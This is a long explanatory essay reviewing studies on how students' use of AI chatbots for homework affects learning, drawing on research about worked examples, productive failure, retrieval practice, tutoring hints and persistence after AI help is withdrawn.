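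Strömberg and colleagues also warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5 to 6% of their total time on school, which seems too little to lower exam scores by a fifth. The researchers suggest that practice problems teach more per hour than other kinds of study, and that students who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource smaller tasks during the week too. The slower users might also have had stricter parents or known more about how to learn with AI. If so, making the fast students spend another 15 minutes on homework might not help.

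The researchers think motivation is a less likely explanation, because fast and slow users had similar exam scores before they took up AI. But a student who works hard and one who finds mathematics easy can get the same mark, and they might respond very differently to a tool that does their homework.

Christian Rojas, Rong Rong and Luke Bloomfield at the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared a class that was free to use AI with one that wasn't. According to the university, the AI class spent less time on homework and exam preparation but had similar exam scores and final grades. Its students also got into habits such as editing the AI's output and catching its mistakes. University students who have chosen a course may well use a chatbot differently from 13-year-olds doing homework.

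The Chinese results fit that guess. Monthly exam scores fell more among younger students, by 24% in lower secondary school compared with 17% in upper secondary. Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and used AI more sparingly. The drop also grew with use, from 5% for students who reported up to an hour of AI a week to 30% for those who reported five hours or more.

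High achievers also lost more. Scores fell by 24% among the third of students who started with the highest scores, compared with 16% among the bottom third. Good grades didn't protect students in the Turkish trial either. One possible reason is that students who used to learn a lot from homework have more to lose by skipping it.

### How much of the Chinese result to believe

Averaged across subjects, the loss in monthly exams was 1.4 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Part of that size comes from the averaging itself. Students who are weak in one subject are often better in another, so their averages across seven to nine subjects vary less than their scores in any one subject. On the scale where the mean is 100, one standard deviation is about 14 points for the overall average but about 26 points for mathematics alone. A 20-point fall is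 therefore almost twice as large in standard deviations for the overall average as for mathematics. The mathematics figure of 0.84 SD is easier to compare with other research.

The Chinese loss is still very large. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20% loss is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial, but percentages make the two look more alike than they are. The Turkish loss was only 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in mathematics. Some of the gap could be because months of outsourcing did more damage than four lessons with a chatbot.

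Published criticism has been mild. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, called the study careful and rigorous in the bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, but described the 1.4 SD effect as "extraordinarily large". For comparison, he cited a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31 SD. He also suggested that parental absence could be another cause of the drop. Many Chinese children live apart from parents who have moved away for work, and their schoolwork suffers. If some of them turned to AI when their parents left, the study's method would attribute the whole drop to AI.

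Strömberg and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. Among students not using AI, they found only five whose average score ever fell by more than 20% within six months. Family upheaval must have affected far more than five of these students, so it can't usually cause a drop that big. It is therefore very unlikely to explain an average drop of 20% among thousands of AI users. Demombynes accepts this and expects the true effect to be only somewhat smaller.

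The starting dates are a bigger worry, because students reported them from memory, up to nearly three years later. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for their AI tools, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that mistakes would do little harm. If students had started earlier than they said, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, but the scores didn't. If students had started later than they said, perhaps because they registered and then ignored the account, the loss would only appear more gradual.

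That doesn't explain the earliest results. The researchers report that the loss after five months of AI use shrank over time, from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, and they suggest that students or teachers were adapting. They found the same pattern when they followed one group that reported starting in October 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the county, came out in August 2023. If these students misremembered and actually started months later, their scores shouldn't yet have fallen by early 2023. Either they were using an earlier tool or something other than AI lowered their scores.

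This affects few students, since most took up AI in late 2024 or 2025. But it makes it less certain that the penalty shrank, because the starting figure of 25% depends on those early dates. The main finding is more certain, because the Turkish trial, which used random assignment, also found higher practice scores and lower exam scores. Unrestricted AI use therefore likely harmed the Chinese students' learning, though it is much less certain that the harm was as large as 0.84 SD.

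### Reading the chats

Researchers can learn from chat logs what students asked for, but they can't learn this from homework times. In Contractor and Reyes's study, undergraduates learned more about topics such as gene editing when they could use AI. A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by how they had used it. Of those who used ChatGPT, 61% used it to help them with the work, mainly by explaining concepts, 9% used it to do the work for them, mainly by drafting the essay, and 27% did both. The other 3% chatted about something else.

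The table shows how many standard deviations each group's results on the two unaided tests and the two essays differed from those of the students who had no AI.

| How students used ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It explained | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| It explained and wrote | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
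| It wrote | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who used ChatGPT as a tutor kept most of their advantage for a week, while those who had it write for them lost theirs. This fits the advice to "learn concepts, not get answers". But only about 70 students used the ChatGPT account they were given, and only about six of them were in the second group. The second group's test result a week later could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54), and even the tutored group's lead was borderline (p = 0.095). The clearest change in the table is the fall in the second group's essay scores from +1.50 to −0.14, but this is weak evidence about learning because ChatGPT had written most of their first essays, so their own were bound to look worse.

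The results for students who did both are hard to reconcile with the advice. They had ChatGPT write part of their essays and still scored at least as well on the tests as those who used it only for explanations. Perhaps letting it draft some text left them more time to read, or perhaps they were just better at using it.

Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so the groups may have differed from the start. The task was an essay, so the results may not carry over to solving equations. The essay results are also less settled than the test scores. In a July 2026 version of the paper, AI access had little effect on essay quality, while the October version reports a borderline gain of 0.24 SD a week later.

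These students already agreed with the advice. When Contractor and Reyes asked them how AI affects learning, more than half said the effect depends on how people use it. Yet more than a third of those who used ChatGPT had let it do at least some of the work.

### How Stanford's review sorts the evidence

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University's SCALE research initiative make nearly the same distinction across a much larger body of research. The November review covers 52 studies that SCALE judged strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in March, and 42 of the 52 tested tools for students. The review separates "AI for producing work", such as completing homework problems, from "AI for learning support", which helps students learn new material or guides their thinking. It concludes that learning support appears to be better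 for learning, "although neither type of use consistently improves learning".

Their evidence on producing work mostly points to harm, but it is thin. It includes the ALEKS records, the six or so essay-drafters in Contractor and Reyes's trial, and a study by Chen and colleagues of just 24 Canadian programming students. In a 2025 trial by Barcaui, Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with ChatGPT or with traditional resources, and the ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. That gap is unusually long, which makes the test a good measure of lasting knowledge. But the ChatGPT group had prepared for only 3.2 hours, against 5.8 for the others, and nobody had told them to let ChatGPT do the work. They may have scored lower because they studied less, regardless of what they asked ChatGPT.

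The results for learning support are more mixed, including in mathematics. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 used Google's Guided Learning, a teaching mode of its Gemini chatbot, in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with normal lessons. The students also worked in pairs, had class discussions and followed goals set by their teachers, so the chatbot may not account for all of the gain. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations on a practice platform with 6,997 US students in grades 6 to 8. The tutor slowed students down and did not improve their learning overall, as measured by a later test.

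Most general-purpose chatbots will both explain and do the work, so someone has to decide afterwards which kind of use a study was mainly about. This sorting becomes circular if they assume that students who learned less must have been after answers. Walker and colleagues offer the kind of use as one possible reason why ChatGPT helped some students and harmed others, and say that the tools, tasks and students differed too. In EdexLive, Lily Fesler, one of the authors, attributed the difference to "the type of tool that's being used". In the review, she and her colleagues say more cautiously that a tool's features, and how schools use it, may matter more than its type.

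The review is also limited as evidence about school mathematics. Most of the new studies took place outside schools, and their academic tests were more often in science and computer science than in mathematics. Strömberg and colleagues' paper is in SCALE's database but not among the 52, so the review's conclusions don't depend on it.

### Trials that assigned the kind of help

The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers rarely randomized how students used AI. They often randomized who had access, as in Contractor and Reyes's trial and in the university course on proofs, but students then used the AI as they liked. The same was true in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, where adults working on fractions could get a solution just by typing "answer?". Those who chose to ask for explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways that raised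 their scores.

Contractor and Reyes found six trials that came closer to assigning how students use AI. Each gave learners the same underlying AI tool and randomly steered some of them towards working with it instead of having it do the work. In four trials, the steered students did better on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where students with GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those with GPT Base. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions.

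Another of the four, by Kreijkes and colleagues, shows why the choice of comparison matters. They had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. Pupils who did both understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot, but so did pupils who only took notes. The trial is good evidence for taking notes but gives no reason to add a chatbot.

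Two trials in SCALE's review compared answers with explanations more directly. Blasco and Charisi gave 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain a chatbot that either showed its reasoning step by step or gave only the solution. Students who saw the steps performed better, which supports asking to see the working, although both groups got the answer. In a trial by Cao and colleagues, 199 US college students received AI feedback on practice tasks about designing teaching materials. Those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation did better on the final test than those who first got encouragement and hints. This feedback was on the students' own work, so it would have shown them what they had got wrong, which a copied homework answer doesn't do.

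All of these trials assigned a tool or an activity. Two of the six trials tested written advice, which is closer to what Science News Explores offered its readers. In one, by Gallegos, students who received guidance on using AI scored 0.22 SD higher. In the other, by Franco and colleagues, guidance made students paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores didn't improve.

In Franco and colleagues' trial, students who copied and pasted heavily scored below the control group's average, so researchers who only observed students, without randomly assigning them to groups, would have blamed the copying. But when guidance reduced the pasting of questions, scores stayed the same. The reduction may have been too small to matter, or students may have found other ways to get answers. Some of the heavy copiers may also have been struggling already, and would have done badly in the exam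 without AI.

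## Effort, hints and worked solutions

The students in Franco and colleagues' study pasted fewer questions into an AI but did no better in the exam. This result fits poorly with the explanation of the harm that Robbie Torney gave in Science News Explores. Torney thinks learning requires friction, and warns that "when it's easy, learning is probably not happening". He says students who don't feel they are working very hard should change how or where they get help.

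His argument has three premises:

1. Students learn by making an effort.
2. How hard the work feels is a rough guide to how much they are learning.
3. AI help takes effort away.

The third premise is the easiest to accept, since the Chinese students who took up AI spent less time on their homework. But AI can also remove effort that teaches students nothing, such as a long search for a missing minus sign. AI's effect on learning therefore depends largely on which kinds of effort help students learn, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots.

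### Recalling instead of rereading

Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read it repeatedly for four five-minute periods. Another read it for one period, then spent three ten-minute periods writing down everything they could remember on a blank sheet, without feedback. A third group read it for three periods and recalled it once. All the students then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they expected to remember the passage in a week. Half of each group took the final test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

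| Group | Times they read the passage | Expected memory (1–7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only reread were the most confident and remembered the least a week later. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each recall period was twice as long as a reading period. But when Roediger and Karpicke made the periods equal in another experiment, students who had recalled the passage once remembered 56% of it after a week, compared with 42% for those who had read it twice.

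This fits Torney's first two premises. A student who rereads a chatbot's explanation until it seems obvious could easily make the same mistake as the confident rereaders. However, the students who practised recalling had already read the passage and remembered about 70% of it on their first attempt. A student who has never learned to multiply out a bracket has nothing to recall, however long she looks at 3(x − 4).

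The psychologist Robert Bjork calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties". They slow students down or cause more mistakes during practice, but improve what they can do later. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) tested one in a small experiment, *The Shuffling of Mathematics Problems Improves Learning*. College students learned to find the volumes of four unusual solids, then practised either one solid at a time or all four mixed together. During practice, students who worked on one solid at a time got 89% right, and those who worked on mixed problems got 60%. A week later, the two groups scored 20% and 63% respectively.

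Students who practise problems on one type of geometric solid at a time know which formula to use before they read the problem. When the problems are mixed, they have to choose the formula themselves, as they would in a test. A student who asks a chatbot how to start each problem doesn't practise making that choice, even if she does all the algebra afterwards.

Not every difficulty is desirable. Bjork himself points out that a difficulty stops being useful if students don't know enough to overcome it.

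### Trying a problem before the lesson

Manu Kapur, who studies learning at ETH Zurich, argues that students can benefit even from problems they don't yet know enough to solve. In his method, productive failure, students work on a problem about a concept they haven't been taught. They nearly always fail, and then they have a lesson on the concept.

Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, compared two classes of 14- and 15-year-old boys in Singapore, 74 students in all. Both had the same teacher and four lessons on the standard deviation. One class spent the first two lessons in groups of three, trying to invent a formula to show which of three footballers had scored most consistently over twenty years. Each group came up with about seven ideas, such as counting how often a player hit his average or adding up the changes from year to year, but none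 found the standard deviation. The teacher then compared their ideas and taught them the formula. In the other class, the teacher explained the formula at the start, and the students solved more problems and also did homework.

Afterwards both classes were equally good at calculating a standard deviation, with average scores of 8.70 and 8.69 out of 10. But on questions about what was wrong with other measures of consistency, the class that had tried first scored 6.12 and the other class 3.01.

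Those questions favoured students who had spent two lessons inventing flawed measures. Kapur and Bielaczyc partly addressed this objection in their next experiment. Before the lesson, one class studied and ranked seven flawed measures that earlier students had invented, each written up clearly. That class scored 3.44 on the same kind of question, while a class that had invented its own measures scored 4.77. Each method was tested with only one class, so differences between the classes could still explain some of the gap. But Kapur found a similar advantage in two randomised trials, reported in *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014). Kapur and Roll's *Productive Failure* (2023) reports an average gain of 0.36 SD in understanding and in applying it to new problems, across 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants.

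This gives some support to Tiago C.P., the high school senior who won't use AI until he has fully attempted a problem. But Kapur and Roll recommend productive failure only for three to five important ideas a semester. A suitable problem allows several approaches, involves little calculation and lets students judge their own attempts by intuition. Most homework exercises aren't like that. Kapur and Roll also say that productive failure is no better than ordinary teaching for routine skills such as manipulating algebra, which a student needs to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5.

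When students try a problem before being taught, the lesson that follows matters as much as the attempt. Loehr, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson taught second-graders what the equals sign means. In their first experiment, with 41 children, those who tried the problems before the lesson learned less than those who had the lesson first. In a second experiment, all the children checked their earlier answers after the lesson, and trying first worked better. A student who struggles with a problem and then asks a chatbot only for the answer misses the lesson. She would get closer to Kapur's method by showing the chatbot her attempt and asking what is wrong with it.

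Hints during the attempt may not add much. In *Learning from Productive Failure* (2015), Kapur describes a study of 109 seventh-graders in three classes. One class had the lesson first, one tried the problem alone and one tried it with hints and questions from the teacher. The class that worked alone did best, and the class with hints did only slightly better than the one that had the lesson first. In a similar study by Loibl and Rummel, hints improved students' attempts but did not significantly increase their learning. As with GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, better work during practice poorly predicted what students would know afterwards.

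### Learning from someone else's solution

The strongest evidence that easy work can teach a lot comes from algebra. In 1985, Sweller and Cooper reported four experiments on worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions. According to Manson and Ayres, some students studied a solution and then solved a similar problem, while others solved all the problems.

Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem and led to better results. The researcher Matuschak summarises the last of the experiments in his published reading notes. After equal study time, students who had studied examples solved similar test problems in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors as students who had practised by solving problems.

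The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner who has no method for 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 has to keep the goal in mind, think of possible steps and remember what she has already tried. She may find x = 17 by chance without noticing which steps would work for the next equation. A worked solution lets her give the steps her full attention.

Sweller and Cooper's students learned more when they were shown solutions in worked examples, so Torney's question about who is doing most of the work would have given the wrong answer. The first premise still holds, because students have to think about an example to learn from it. The second premise is harder to defend, because the students who solved every problem spent longer on each one and learned less.

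Sweller and Cooper found that worked examples helped only with problems that had the same structure as the examples. They concluded that students may need considerable practice on more varied problems before they grasp the general rules. A worked example of 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 might not help a student much in solving (x − 4)/3 = 2x + 5.

Later research confirms that worked examples help on average. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 SD. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, says the studies compared worked examples with more standard methods, such as solving practice problems. Learning & the Brain, which runs conferences for teachers, points out that not all the studies agreed.

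Students didn't necessarily learn more from the examples when they put in more effort. Barbieri and colleagues found smaller benefits in studies that added prompts for students to explain the steps to themselves, although Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000) had recommended this in *Learning from Examples*. Students may learn much more from explaining a step that puzzles them than from explaining one they already understand.

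Poor layout can also make an example harder to follow without helping students learn. Atkinson and colleagues describe geometry experiments by Tarmizi and Sweller in which worked examples lost their advantage over ordinary problem-solving when students had to match a written explanation to a separate diagram. The advantage returned when the researchers put the explanation into the diagram. Chatbots can cause a similar problem. Amelie M., the other student Science News Explores interviewed, complained of "long, long paragraphs" that can be more overwhelming than helpful.

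### When students should rely on AI less

Amanda Brown, the Colorado mathematics teacher, told Science News Explores that students can use AI for help with something new but should use it less as they become familiar with the subject. Research on worked examples largely supports her. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe an "expertise reversal effect", in which examples help beginners but more experienced students learn better by solving problems. Kalyuga and colleagues had demonstrated it in 2001 with trade apprentices, who at first learned more from worked examples but, after more training, learned more from solving problems.

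The effect also occurs with kinds of help other than worked examples. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. With a lot of help rather than a little, beginners learned about 0.5 SD more, while students who already knew the subject well learned about 0.4 SD less.

Atkinson and colleagues explain the change with a theory that divides learning a skill into four overlapping stages. Students start by copying the pattern of an example, then put the rule into words. With longer practice they can apply the rule quickly, almost without thinking, and eventually they remember the solutions to many familiar problems. Examples are most useful at the start. Students need to solve problems themselves to become quick and accurate, and an AI that keeps showing them the steps takes away that practice.

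The weak point in Brown's advice is the word "familiar". The students who reread a passage about sea otters 14 times must have found it very familiar, but they forgot more than half of it within a week. Solving a problem without help is a better sign that it's time to stop asking. Brown also applies research on carefully prepared teaching materials to chatbots, which will keep showing full solutions as long as a student asks for them.

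Her advice also seems to conflict with Kapur's. She would allow help when a topic is new, which is when Kapur would withhold it. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the studies made different comparisons. Sweller and Cooper compared studying solutions with solving problems. Kapur gave both of his classes a full lesson and changed only whether it came before or after the students' own attempts. The studies also measured different things. Sweller and Cooper found that students who studied solutions did algebra faster and more accurately. Kapur found that students who tried problems before the lesson understood the concept better, but he found no difference in calculation.

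A student could therefore reasonably start with a worked example when learning to solve equations, and with her own attempt when meeting an idea like the standard deviation. The two camps still disagree about how often students should start a new idea with an attempt that fails.

### How much help to give

Anyone who designs a lesson or a tutor has to decide when to give students information and when to withhold it. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who developed computer tutors at Carnegie Mellon University, called this the "assistance dilemma". Students may get stuck or practise a mistake if they get too little help, and may have nothing left to work out if they get too much. The right amount depends on the student and the task, and it changes as the student learns.

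Human tutors face the same decision. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to take the next step. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing a child the whole solution and asking the child to repeat it, which is more or less teaching by worked example, and Wood and Middleton called the results "disastrous". But a small child probably can't remember a whole puzzle, whereas a student can keep a written solution to an equation in view and go through it line by line.

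Koedinger and Aleven's computer tutors handled the dilemma by giving help in stages. When a student asked for a hint, the first was general, perhaps a reminder of the relevant rule. If she kept clicking, the hints became more specific until the last one gave the answer. The tutors also recorded every click. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues point out in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems* that these detailed records, together with controlled experiments in real classrooms, make such tutors well suited to research on how students manage their own learning.

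Aleven and Koedinger found that students working on geometry often clicked straight through to the last hint, too fast to have read the earlier ones. In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues described a wider habit they called "gaming the system", in which students got answers by clicking through the hints or guessing until the tutor accepted an answer. Students who frequently gamed the system scored substantially lower on a later test than students who had started with similar knowledge but never did it. Gaming was much more strongly linked to poor learning than any other way of avoiding work, including chatting to classmates. The students who gamed the system may have differed in other ways, and Baker and colleagues suspected that some had come to believe they couldn't do the mathematics.

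These tutors were built to teach and gave hints before answers, yet students were using them to avoid mathematics long before ChatGPT. But not everyone who clicked through to the answer was avoiding work. In 2008, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines studied what students did after reaching the last hint, which gave the answer. Some typed it in and moved on. Others paused first, and longer pauses went with more learning. The researchers suggested that these students were treating the answer as a worked example and explaining it to themselves.

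It also proved hard to improve learning by correcting how students asked for help. Roll, Aleven and colleagues added a program to the geometry tutor that warned students when they used hints badly, for instance by clicking through them too fast. Students got better at using hints but didn't learn more geometry.

### Two early experiments with AI explanations

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Pardos and Bhandari tested whether its solutions could serve as worked examples (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 2024). They recruited adults on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 274 who finished took a three-question test in algebra or statistics, practised on five problems, and took the same test again. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of help each person could get during practice. Everyone could ask for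 the answer. One group could also read hints written by human tutors, and another could also read a full solution written by ChatGPT.

| Help during practice | First test | Second test | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |
| Answer and tutors' hints | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
| Answer and ChatGPT's solution | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |

The participants who could read ChatGPT's solutions gained significantly more than those who could get only the answer, as research on worked examples would predict. This is one of the more direct comparisons of an AI explanation with an answer alone. But the ChatGPT group started almost 12 points lower, partly because more of its members happened to get college algebra, the hardest subject. That left them more room to improve, and on the second test they were only 3.5 points ahead of the answer-only group. The difference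 between ChatGPT's solutions and the tutors' hints could easily be due to chance.

The second test followed immediately and repeated the same three questions, so it shows little about lasting knowledge or new problems. Pardos and Bhandari also removed ChatGPT's incorrect solutions before anyone saw them. ChatGPT had got 32% of the problems wrong, although taking the most common of ten answers cut the error rate in algebra to 2% or less. Current chatbots rarely get such problems wrong, so the experiment is more relevant to them than the 32% error rate suggests.

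Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, randomly assigned about 1,200 participants to try each practice problem either before or after seeing the correct answer. Some saw only the answer, while others also got an explanation written by an AI. Everyone then took a test on new problems.

Participants who saw the AI's explanations did better than those who saw only answers, especially if they had tried the problem first. This supports Tiago's rule more directly than Kapur's research does, because the participants were doing ordinary practice problems and the help came from an AI. But the explanations also appeared to help participants who read them before trying the problem, as worked examples do.

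More recent evidence on answers and hints often comes from students who chose which kind of help to use. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* (2026) describes students who had access to both a chatbot that gave answers and an AI reviewer that withheld them. Students who used the chatbot more did worse in exams, and those who used the reviewer more did better. The newsletter acknowledges that this is only a correlation. Students needed some work of their own for the reviewer to check, so those who used it most had probably already made an attempt.

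### Useful effort and wasted time

The kind of effort that helps a student with 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 depends on what she already knows. If she has solved similar equations before, she should try to recall the steps before opening a chatbot, and mix these equations with other kinds of problem so that she also practises choosing the method. If she has never seen such an equation, half an hour of guesswork will probably teach her less than a few minutes with a worked solution, as long as she then covers it up and solves the next equation alone. When she meets a new idea, a failed attempt can be worth a whole lesson if a teacher, or perhaps an AI, then explains what it missed.

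Some effort is wasted however much a student already knows, such as piecing together a badly organised explanation, reading a clear one for the fourth time, or guessing until the software accepts an answer, which can take up a whole lesson. It is less clear how long she should struggle before asking for help. Kapur's students spent two full lessons on a problem designed for that kind of struggle, and none of these experiments compared shorter struggles with longer ones, so they can't justify a rule such as "try for ten minutes first".

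## Dependence on AI help

A student who turns to AI as soon as a problem looks hard may struggle when she has to work without it. Most of the teachers in SIAM's 2026 poll agreed that AI can become a crutch. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), the trial with Brazilian business students, uses the same word. According to Exame's *Estudar com IA piora as notas dos alunos, aponta relatório da OCDE* (2026), the OECD also uses it in its report on PISA 2025, an international test of 15-year-olds, which advises that AI should be a support and not a crutch.

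Doing worse without AI than with it isn't enough to make AI a crutch in this sense. What matters is whether the student would have done better if she had never had it:

dependence = unaided result after working without AI − unaided result after working with AI

The result can be a test score or a measure of how long someone keeps trying. Suppose a student gets 90% of her homework right with a chatbot and then scores 60% on a test. If she would have scored 70% after doing the homework alone, her dependence is 10 points. If she would have scored 60% anyway, the chatbot inflated her homework score but did not lower her test score.

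A student can become dependent on AI help because she missed out on practice, became less willing to persist, or lost a skill she once had. Researchers need different evidence to identify each cause.

Missed practice is the simplest form of dependence. A student who copies the solutions to a set of equations doesn't learn to solve them. Ke and colleagues, writing in 2026 about medical training, call this "never-skilling". A trial that ends with an unaided test, like the one in Turkey, can detect it, and the ALEKS records are consistent with it. But an exam score alone doesn't show whether a student couldn't do a problem or gave up on it.

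To measure persistence, researchers have to record how often or how soon people give up. To detect the loss of an existing skill, they need unaided tests from before and after people started using AI. They also need a comparison group, because people also forget things when they don't use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who already knew how to perform colonoscopies detected fewer precancerous growths without AI after they had got used to working with it, but the study had no randomly chosen comparison group. School students are mostly still acquiring the skills they ask AI about, so they are more likely to miss practice than to lose a skill they already have.

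PISA can't detect any of the three. Exame reports that, on average across OECD countries, students who don't use chatbots for schoolwork score higher in science than those who do. Among students who use AI "to help me learn", weekly users did about as well as non-users, while daily users and those who used it twice a month or less did worse. Each student was tested only once and chose how much to use AI, and weaker students may have needed more help.

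### Taking the AI away without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, is the most direct test of persistence. It reports three randomised experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, with 1,222 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems that progressed from easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. For the first 12 problems, the AI group had a sidebar with GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and its solution, so participants could get a correct answer at once. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. Anyone could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

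The table shows what happened on the three test problems in each experiment. The last column is what remains after subtracting the solved and skipped problems.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, corrected repeat | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
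| Reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because exclusions could account for all of it. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. In the AI group, such people could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. As a result, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 control participants but only 6 of the 191 with AI, and a few of these may have been dropped for failing an attention check. If the 43 would have solved one in ten of the test problems, including them would lower the control group's average to 57%, the same as the AI group's.

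Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 new people. This time everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded anyone who got none right, about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to those three problems and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost something from the screen.

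The gap shrank to six points, or 0.20 SD, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.36. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). So the repeat confirms that people did worse on fractions after AI help than after working alone, but not that they gave up more often, at least when everyone in the AI group is counted.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, the US college admission test. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. On those three, the AI group solved fewer and skipped more. Both differences were statistically clear (0.42 SD each), although only 168 people remained after exclusions. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since that was too little time to read the text. Because the AI group used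 AI for reading and was then tested on reading, the experiment doesn't show that AI help in one subject makes people give up sooner in another.

In all three experiments, about half of the gap in solved problems comes from more skipping and the other half from more wrong answers. Lost persistence may explain more than half of the gap, since it could lead people to type in careless guesses as well as skip problems. Missed practice may explain the other wrong answers.

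The participants had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on their answers and the researchers had told them that mistakes carried no penalty. A student who skips a question in an exam has much more to lose. The control group also had rather good practice conditions, because anyone who gave a wrong answer immediately saw the correct solution. Homework done without AI often comes back days later, if the teacher marks it at all, so AI help might have done better in a comparison with ordinary homework.

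Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After getting a few answers in seconds, people may find ordinary work unusually slow and be more tempted to ask the AI again. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do, so they may underestimate themselves. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing a useful tool halfway through. That annoyance could disappear by the next day, but nobody in these experiments took a later test.

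In the university course on proofs, less confident students used the chatbot more, which offers a little support for the idea about self-knowledge. If heavy use also lowers confidence, low confidence and heavy use could reinforce each other. But *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* links chatbot use to confidence measured beforehand, so it shows at most that less confident students use AI more, not that using AI lowers their confidence.

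### Answers, hints and people who never asked

At the end of the corrected fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used GPT-5. Their answers broadly matched the chat records, at least for those who said they hadn't used it. The scores before the experiment are approximate, calculated from the average changes the researchers report.

| Use of GPT-5 | People | Solved before, unaided | Solved afterwards, unaided | Skipped afterwards |
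|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

Those who mainly took answers from the AI had a solve rate 12 points lower than the control group's and skipped almost twice as many problems. They were also the only group to do worse than on their own first test. The difference in skipping was statistically significant for this group (p = 0.033), although it was too small to detect in the AI group as a whole.

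The 11-point drop probably occurred because these adults were less warmed up than people who had just worked through 11 problems, or less inclined to try. They are very unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions within 15 minutes. Only a longer study could show whether keeping up the same habit for months weakens a skill people already have.

People who asked for hints solved 76% of the test problems, about the same as the control group. So hints appeared to do no harm but gave no advantage over practising alone and seeing the solution after a mistake. Rosen (2026) was more hopeful in *Is AI making us dumber?*, the October follow-up in Science News Explores, writing that tools offering guidance can help people hone their skills. The hint-takers scored about five points higher than on their first test, a slightly larger gain than the control group's, but they also started lower, which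 left them more room to improve.

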